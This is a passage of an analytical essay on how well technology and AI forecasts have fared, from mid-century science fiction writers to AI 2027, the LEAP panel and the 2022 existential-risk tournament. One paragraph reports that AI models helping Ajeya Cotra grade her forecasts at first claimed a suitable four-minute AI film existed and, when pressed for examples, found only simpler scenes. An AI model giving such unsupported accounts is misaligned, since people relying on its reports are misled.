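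The bias is more serious in Luu's second group. He admits that he chose the good predictors from memory, which could introduce several biases. He argues that Yegge's record was probably not a lucky streak, because Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him. That is a fair answer for one person, but it doesn't tell us how many people with equally deep knowledge were wrong. Luu gives one example, Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who had information as good as his predecessors' and said that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Deep knowledge may well help, but to find out how much, we would need to choose experts before looking at their results.

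More data could settle the question of sampling. Arb's study has 458 predictions but only three predictors, and Clarke alone made 325 of them, so the total is weak evidence about futurists in general. Another approach is to sample documents instead of celebrities. For a study by Mullins, the firm Bryce Space and Technology extracted at least 400 forecasts from 17 documents, recorded the method and time frame of each, and checked whether and when the events had happened.

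### Easy predictions

Some of the novelists' hits were very safe predictions. Heinlein predicted that there would be no time travel and that we would still be looking for a cure for the common cold. Elsewhere he predicted that medicine would conquer the common cold, so one of his two predictions about it was bound to be right.

Arb's difficulty ratings should help with this. The table below uses Karnofsky's totals and leaves out ambiguous predictions and near misses.

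| Writer | Easier predictions (1–3) | Difficult predictions (4–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 13 of 31 right (42%) | 10 of 21 right (48%) |
| Clarke | 115 of 253 right (45%) | 14 of 24 right (58%) |
| Heinlein | 18 of 43 right (42%) | 1 of 17 right (6%) |

Luu complains that Kurzweil's correct predictions were dull and his bold ones failed. The complaint also fits Heinlein, but not Asimov and Clarke, who did at least as well on difficult predictions as on easier ones. Karnofsky gives them credit for this, but it is also a reason to distrust the difficulty ratings. If the ratings measured how hard a prediction was, the success rate should fall as difficulty rises, and predictions of things that were "already generally known" should hardly ever fail.

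The graders worked in 2022 and knew how things had turned out, so they may have found it easier to see foresight in a prediction that came true. The definition of the top grade, "prescient", probably makes this more likely. Some ratings are also odd. In Arb's file on Clarke, a 1986 prediction of "antideath hormone therapy" by 2002 has the lowest difficulty rating, although it was wrong and surely not common knowledge. Karnofsky disagreed when the graders lowered their rating for one of Clarke's best predictions, that satellites would let people do business from Tahiti or Bali as easily as from London.

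So the existing ratings can't show how much of the record consists of easy predictions. To find out, we would need evidence from the time, as with Kurzweil. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested looking up what sceptics said when the predictions were new, and whether they had good reasons. A 1960s survey of experts about the same inventions would be even better.

### Vague statements

Luu would have refused to grade many of the statements Arb marked as right, some of which hardly look like predictions. Clarke wrote in 1986 that, with the military paying for robots, we should start worrying about a higher level of values for them. Arb's grader called this "almost too vague to mean anything" but still marked it as right. In an earlier book, Clarke wrote that we "may one day" have machines that build solid objects from the atoms up. Arb gave this a deadline of 1997 and marked it as a correct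 prediction of 3D printing.

But Arb also counted some vague statements against Clarke. Clarke wrote in the same book that the time may come when even the bulkiest cargoes travel by air, and Arb marked this wrong for 2020. He also said that long-distance surgery would certainly come one day. Arb marked that wrong because such surgery was still rare and unreliable by the deadline Arb had supplied. Clarke could fairly object, since he had given no date. Including vague statements therefore adds misses as well as hits, and we can't say whether it raises the score without regrading the whole list.

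Luu's own rule has a drawback too. He excludes predictions that say "may" and then criticises futurists for being too certain. This annoyed one of his readers at first, but the reader decided that the exclusion and the criticism were mostly unrelated, because a "may" with no probability attached is useless for building a track record. The reader is right about scoring, but a futurist who hedged most claims and was firm about a few would look more reckless in Luu's sample than in the original book.

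Even careful readers disagree about what a prediction meant. Heinlein predicted that a giant radar network and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb at first marked this as right, apparently because of autopilots. A reader objected that Heinlein had meant central control by computer and was simply wrong. Arb, which paid for corrections, changed the grade to ambiguous. The same reader also disputed Arb's decision to mark as wrong Heinlein's 1949 prediction that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb kept that grade because the surrounding passage describes an elderly aunt who has retired to the Moon, so Heinlein evidently meant travel for ordinary people.

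In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tried using language models to extract and grade predictions. A model extracted 15 predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles, in which Arb had found 14. Ten matched Arb's, and the model gave seven of those the same grade. Its grades were generally harsher. Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement isn't strong evidence that Arb's grades were right. A model could, with little effort, grade the novelists and Luu's futurists by the same rules, which nobody has yet done, and this would show how much of the gap comes from the grading. It would not show whether strict or charitable reading is better, because that depends on whether we want to know if a forecaster's words were true or if they were roughly right.

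### Fine compared with what?

Karnofsky concedes he has no numerical benchmark for calling a record "fine". He compares the novelists with what we might expect of a thoughtful person trying something without much preparation. Luu judges his futurists against their own boasts and against people like Yegge. Muehlhauser declines to say how good a 45% hit rate is, because nobody asked experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 innovations.

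As with the State of AI Report, a coin toss is too demanding a baseline, because few detailed claims about 2014 would have come true by chance. Getting 44% right could be very good, or poor if most of the claims simply continued existing trends. Comparing the novelists with Yegge is also unfair, because he was predicting five or ten years ahead in his own industry, while they were predicting at least 30 years ahead across all of technology. Luu answers that futurists' short-range predictions are also bad. That supports his low opinion of the futurists but doesn't provide a benchmark for a fifty-year forecast.

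Comparisons within a single study are safer because the same graders judged both sides. By Karnofsky's totals, the three novelists got 110 of 216 predictions right about what technology would be able to do (51%), but only 61 of 173 about how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). Each of the three did better on capability. The earlier essay *Futurism's Track Record* similarly argues that futurists have shown little ability to foresee the social consequences of technology or which feasible products people will want. In Albright's study, about 80% of forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

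### Does a fair score support relying on forecasts today?

Karnofsky argues that modern forecasts about AI should do better than the novelists' because they involve much more work. He cites surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, reports that took thousands of hours, and forecasters who have trained themselves to state well-calibrated probabilities. Luu thinks these are superficial features of good forecasting, and that a probability is of little use unless it comes from deep knowledge of the subject.

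His main example is Bio Anchors, an Open Philanthropy report that estimates when AI will transform the world from the amount of computing that might be needed. Karnofsky's summary of it gives a chance of about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Luu objected that the answer depends heavily on how cheap computing becomes, which the report's author, who was not a hardware specialist, had largely guessed. He also wrote that a sixfold change in computing would raise one of the probabilities from 34% to 52%, but corrected the figure to more than 800-fold after readers pointed out the error. One of those readers, who disclosed that he was married to the report's author, added that raising the probability from 34% to 78% takes a change of about ten-million-fold. These figures make the model look much less sensitive to computing than Luu had suggested, though they don't show that its other assumptions are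 right.

In the discussion that Linch started, Zach Stein-Perlman said that bad predictions by past futurists should barely change our view of a careful modern analysis, because we can examine its reasoning directly. Linch replied with Luu's argument that the modern work resembles past futurism more than it resembles the methods of superforecasters. David Johnston defended stating probabilities even without deep knowledge, as a way of spreading belief sensibly over the possibilities. A reader of Karnofsky's post guessed that the desire to look respectable would make surveys and long reports do somewhat worse than the novelists.

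Old forecasts can show which kinds of argument tend to fail, though Stein-Perlman is right that Toffler's bad arguments don't make a good one worse. Their evidence on extrapolating trends is mixed. Albright credits the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends in cost and capability that were already visible in 1967. Luu found that Toffler, writing three years later, extrapolated trends such as the rising speed of travel shortly before they stopped. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI therefore need a reason to think it will last, and a hit rate from the 1960s doesn't give them one. Only the results of the modern forecasts can show whether the extra work has made them more accurate.

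Karnofsky argues only that we should take the idea of a most important century seriously if AI forecasts might be like Asimov's and might be like Heinlein's. If those two possibilities are equally likely, the writers' results on difficult predictions imply about a 27% chance of being right. Nobody should ignore that chance of something so important, but it would be a poor basis for a plan that works only if the forecast is correct. The figure may also be too high because an AI that outpaces human scientists would, as another reader objected, be a much bigger change than anything in Karnofsky's examples from the novelists.

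## How have AI forecasts made since 2021 fared?

Holden Karnofsky expected modern AI forecasts to do better than the science fiction writers' because much more work goes into them. Enough of the modern forecasts have now reached their deadlines for a first check. Most include numbers and dates, so graders avoid many of the arguments over wording that surround Ray Kurzweil's record. The verdict can still depend on what graders average, when they grade and which questions they count.

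### A scenario from 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's near future. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. For each year in the 2021 essay, he wrote the most plausible continuation he could think of, treating the years he had already described as history. Errors accumulate under this method, and Kokotajlo never expected every detail to come true.

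Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo. The essay predicted that training costs would exceed $100 million in 2023 and that AI companies would earn them back that year, and Collier counts both predictions as correct. It placed the American fight with China over chip restrictions in 2024, two years later than it happened. For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that bigger models would go out of fashion. Developers would let models run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several models divide up a task and check one another's work, which is a fair description of today's AI agents. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and says the number is already in the billions.

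The misses mostly concern society and industry. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda to become so effective that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology. Nothing like that happened, though he says he is unsure how much hidden propaganda there is. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but the factories ran late and the shortage got worse. He also thought developers would create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research instead.

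Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein also did better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how society would use it. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities in his essay, and neither he nor Collier counted how many of its predictions came true, so the essay has a good reputation but no score. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the date could take the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years after it appeared. The blog's author helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a disinterested judge.

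### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest ran the AI 2025 survey, which collected numerical forecasts from 421 people recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results, including scores on RE-Bench, where 1 matches a strong human solution.

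| Benchmark | Tasks | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

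The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement had a median forecast for the end of 2025 below what o3 had already scored by the end of 2024. The 40% forecast includes many answers from people who had just seen o3's score.

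Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They reasoned that companies were optimising their models for this benchmark and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Both points were true, but the median respondent expected one model to solve more problems than all the models Epoch AI had ever tested had solved together, which was 87%. Respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking.

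Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, and the 30% forecast accounts for most of that score. But three questions about one company's decisions are too few to judge anyone's forecasting ability.

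The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The survey asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's starting figure. The same growth from Epoch AI's figure gives about $21.8 billion, which is too low by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9. The remaining error came from the respondents, who underestimated growth that turned out to be nearly fivefold.

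Respondents, however, overestimated public concern. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Open Philanthropy found a different pattern in an earlier Metaculus tournament, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Anyone who had corrected for those errors in 2025 would have raised their benchmark forecasts, making them more accurate for Cybench but less accurate for SWE-bench Verified. They would also have lowered their revenue forecast, which was already far too low.

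### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a leading company whose AI takes over all its coding and then improves itself to superintelligence during 2027. It is too early to know whether those events will happen, but the scenario also gives many figures for the months before them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, used these figures to estimate how fast real events were moving compared with it.

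They call their measure the pace of progress and define it in words. A pace of 1 means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. One formula that fits this definition is

pace = s/t,

where t is the time since the scenario began and s is the time the scenario needed to reach the level that reality has reached at t. OpenAI, for instance, was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI's got there in October. Two to three months of predicted growth therefore took about six months, which is a pace of between a third and a half. Lifland later gave the figure as 44%.

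Across all their measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress at the end of 2025 was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. They used this figure to redate the rest of the scenario, in which the rise to superintelligence runs from about 21 to about 33 months after April 2025. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation assumes that everything moves at the same constant speed. They expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, and allowing for this gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

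Progress on SWE-bench Verified was again slower than forecast. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about 19% of the predicted pace, assuming the scenario's score rose in a straight line. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

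The combined figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gives between 58% and 66%, because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies use to build it. That is a good reason, and it also gave them the less flattering result. But the choice of average changes the figure by ten points or more, so a change of that size from one report to the next is not very meaningful.

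A forecast's score can also depend on which version is graded. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a system can complete 80% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this "time horizon" was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from their April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they had shared, which contained an error. Comparing progress with the model is a better test of their reasoning, but using the graph is fairer to readers who had relied on it.

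The lowest score was a pace of 17% for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's own AI software research. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, took this as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low figure came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. In a made-up example, a scenario has uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.35. Uplift grows as much as predicted, but it ends the year only 0.05 above the scenario's starting value. That is a sixth of the predicted rise, so the formula gives a pace of 17%. The formula can't distinguish an error about the starting point from slow progress.

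In a later note, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis of data up to July 2026. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. Some of the increase probably reflects faster progress, but the August grading also leaves out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the bad miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but a track record should keep past misses. The August review also found new misses. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened. The worst numerical error was in the prediction of how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

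A pace below 100% is not necessarily a failure, because not all the authors expected the scenario to come true on time. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, but Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. If AI reached it in 2030, the pace up to then would be about 40%. Progress at 65% or 75% is slower than in the scenario but faster than his median implied.

Outside graders broadly agree with the self-assessment. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* follows 53 of the predictions and finds most of the capability predictions behind schedule. It does not find the same delay in safety and security, where Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

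Grades given to a forecast before it resolves can also sound firmer than they are. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reviews eight major predictions from a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It marks three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong. Only the last of these grades is final so far, because the predictions marked as on track could still fail.

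### Ten tasks for 2026

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI 2025 survey, although she too had badly underestimated revenue. In January 2026 she named an easier and a harder task in each of five kinds of work. She gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reports how these forecasts stood on 13 August.

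| Kind of work | Task given 80% | Status | Task given 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
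| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Disputed |

Cotra's impression was that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports a somewhat lower figure. If her probabilities were right, we should expect AI to complete five tasks by the end of the year, four of the easier ones and one of the harder ones. About 60% of the time had passed by mid-August, so an even spread would give three. She counts three as done or probably done, and the disputed mathematics paper would make four. On that basis, AI was between exactly on schedule and a third ahead. Her estimate may still be right, because AI keeps improving and might complete more of the tasks late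 in the year. With only ten tasks, though, one debatable judgment can change the result substantially.

The dispute about the mathematics paper concerns Cotra's wording. By August, AI agents had found computer-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. But she had asked for a paper, and several people told her that the agents still couldn't explain such work well enough to write one. She had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and felt that AI had beaten her prediction in spirit. A strict grader would wait for the paper. The choice affects the score, because a forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no.

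The birthday party is hard to score for the same reason as Turing's forecast. Both concern what AI could do, and perhaps nobody has gone to the trouble of having an AI system plan a party from start to finish. Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, help with the grading. Fable judged that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, but Sol disagreed. Fable also judged at first that AI had made a suitable four-minute film, but when Cotra pressed the models for examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

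### Mathematics, 28 years early

In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by then. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

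If we treat the median as a single-date forecast, its ranked score is about 28 years. That is close to the 30 years for Simon and Newell's chess prediction, though the median was too late rather than too early. The error is much larger as a ratio, since the researchers expected to wait about 29 years for something that took less than two. They were off by a factor of roughly 17, compared with four for chess.

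A panel assembled the following year did better, though its answers are harder to score. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which covered 339 experts. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

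The 60% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable, but Lehmann's rule about early grading would exclude it until 2040. The forecast also doesn't show how the experts divided their 60% among the years. Someone who thought success in 2026 almost impossible could have given the same answer as someone who expected it any day. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had given a 7% chance by December 2027, which shows much more clearly how surprised he was.

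In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this false. McLau's date was only about eight months before the breakthrough, whereas the researchers' median was 28 years after it. Yet under hit-or-miss scoring, McLau's forecast is a miss, while a researcher's forecast of "by 2054" is a hit.

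The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath were also too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd thinks he went wrong on such questions for two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next step of the same size may be from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

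### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and concluded in October 2026 that almost everyone had underestimated it. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These are the main numerical forecasts he used, nearly all from LEAP.

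| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Well below Todd's | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |
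| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Four of the five deadlines were still more than two months away when Todd wrote. A record score can only rise, so a forecast of it can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until the deadline. Grading early therefore tends to find underestimates. The one forecast in the table that looks too optimistic, Todd's own $225 billion, is still open for this reason. The bias affects the number of underestimates he found more than their size, since a forecast of 32% will stay at least 62 points too low once the score has reached 94%.

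The question about work has a different flaw. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a starting figure of 2% of working hours for late 2024, from a study whose revised version implies about 4.1%. People who answered 4% for the end of 2025 were therefore predicting that the share would double. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, the share grew by only about 40%. In that case the forecasters underestimated the level but overestimated its growth, so this result is little evidence that they underestimated AI.

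Todd's choice of questions matters even more. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's time horizon all measure performance on mathematics or programming tasks, mostly with answers that a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so one advance in training is likely to raise all three scores, and they aren't independent evidence. Revenue is more independent, and it also exceeded forecasts. Even *AI 2027* put the biggest AI company's revenue at only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

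None of the questions is about robots, and hardly any of the scored forecasts are, so they can't settle whether AI is slower to arrive in the physical world, as people often say. Kokotajlo's error about chip factories fits that view, although he rejects it as a general rule. LEAP has begun to ask about robotics. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted in 2025 that home robots in 2026 would be "all demo and very little product", which can be graded at the end of that year.

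"Almost everyone" also depends on whom one asks. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, while Todd's 32% was for a year later. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Taylor's collection of public statements gives nearly the reverse of Todd's result. Of twelve predictions about 2025, Taylor judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false to some degree, and nine of those ten were too optimistic. Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to be enthusiasts. LEAP chose its experts first and then asked them all the same questions, so it is better evidence about expert opinion in general. People who hear forecasts mostly through headlines and social media see a selection like Taylor's, and may reasonably feel that AI keeps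 arriving late.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier. Todd's verdict applies to the forecasts they made in 2025 and may not apply to the newer ones.

Todd's praise for company leaders has the weakest support, because he gives no scored list of their predictions. He says only that a listener would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, which at the upper end is an error of a factor of three. The typical panel member expected METR's time horizon to take about 16 months from August 2025 to reach three hours, and it took about eight, an error of a factor of two. The panel was much less accurate on FrontierMath, so Todd may be right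 about who did best overall. But the leaders' errors look small partly because they were predicting only a few months ahead.

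## How much does a track record say about the next forecast?

People grade old forecasts partly to decide whom to believe about the future. Benjamin Todd's ranking of forecasting groups, for instance, is more useful if the groups that predicted 2026 best will also predict 2036 best. A large 2022 tournament allows a partial test of that assumption.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, wanted to know, among other things, whether people who forecast the next few years accurately tended to share a particular view of the dangers over the rest of the century. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute graded the forecasts on them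 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome, with figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

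| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, though they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the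 two groups were about equally accurate.

Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. So a good score in this tournament may partly reflect a tendency to predict little change, which did badly on the AI questions.

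Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, from AI or anything else. This shows that accurate short-run forecasters agree with one another about the year 2100 no more than the others do, so we can't settle the dispute by siding with the people who have the best scores. Those forecasters may still be better at judging 2100, but nobody can check that yet.

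An earlier paper on the tournament makes this result less surprising. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If worried and unworried participants made similar forecasts for 2024, we can't learn much from that year's outcomes about which group is right.

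### How much of a score is luck?

A real difference in skill can take many questions to show up. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 100-question tournaments in which he knew the true probability of every event. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was typically off by 15 only 78% of the time.

Winning a large forecasting contest is poor evidence of being the best forecaster. In a simulation by Aldous with 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly the same probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Among the many slightly worse forecasters, a few happened to err in the direction that events took, and they scored higher. When Aldous made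 the whole field less accurate, better forecasters won more often, though still less often than one would guess. He also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, which exaggerates the effect because real contestants read the same news.

MacKay (2025) recounts in *Who has the best probabilities?* that he won the first football prediction tournament in his mathematics department with rough estimates, then did much worse once his colleagues began to use published team ratings. The runner-up in that first tournament, an eminent pure mathematician, had submitted probabilities inferred from bookmakers' odds. That is a good way to forecast football, and it would have given him an excellent track record, but it wouldn't help him with a question on which no bookmaker offers odds. When a question is of a new kind, we most need to know where a forecaster's accuracy comes from, and a score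 doesn't show that.

### Correlated errors

Suppose a forecaster makes twenty forecasts about AI benchmarks, and one trend drives all the benchmark scores. A forecaster who misjudges that trend will get most of the forecasts wrong, so the record contains far less information than twenty independent forecasts would.

We can put a number on this. Suppose there are n questions, and that the forecaster's results on any two of them have correlation r. The variance of the average result is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the questions were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

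effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the formula for repeated answers from a language model, but the same algebra applies to forecasts. With twenty questions and a correlation r of 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. More questions of the same sort hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found the same for estimates from dependent sources in general, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

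Nobody seems to have measured r for errors in AI forecasts, but AI systems' scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a single factor accounts for 90% of the variance in models' scores on five benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. Epoch AI warns that such figures are high partly because a 2025 model beats a 2019 model on practically anything. That hardly matters here, because the general rise in scores over time is what a forecaster has to predict.

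These correlations are between scores, though, and forecasters' errors may be less alike. Respondents to the AI 2025 survey, for instance, erred in both directions. So 0.5 is only an illustration.

How we read the 2022 tournament depends heavily on how correlated the four AI outcomes were. If they were independent, and we treat each group as a single forecaster, we can multiply the probabilities in the table. The superforecasters then gave the whole set of outcomes a chance of about 1 in 32,000 and the experts about 1 in 500, so the results favour the experts by a factor of 65. If instead a single trend decided everything, so that any world with an olympiad gold medal also had the three high scores, each group's chance for the whole set is just its chance for the gold medal. That was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, so the factor falls to less than 4. The four results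 would then count as a single surprise, which is still evidence that the experts understood AI better, but much weaker evidence.

The same reasoning applies to people. If the errors of any two forecasters had a correlation of 0.5, all 169 participants together would be worth about two independent ones. They did better than that suggests, since the median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. But a median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, and both groups' forecasts were too low on all four AI tests.

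Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they argue that this consistency across independent methods strengthens the evidence. It does, but probably by less than they think, because the survey respondents and traders have been watching the same AI systems improve, and many of them have read the same models.

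### The argument from past failure

Critics of AI forecasts often appeal to a simpler track record. They argue that people have been announcing dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and that each date has passed without it. Today's dates, they say, come from the same sort of enthusiasts with similar reasons, so they will probably fail too.

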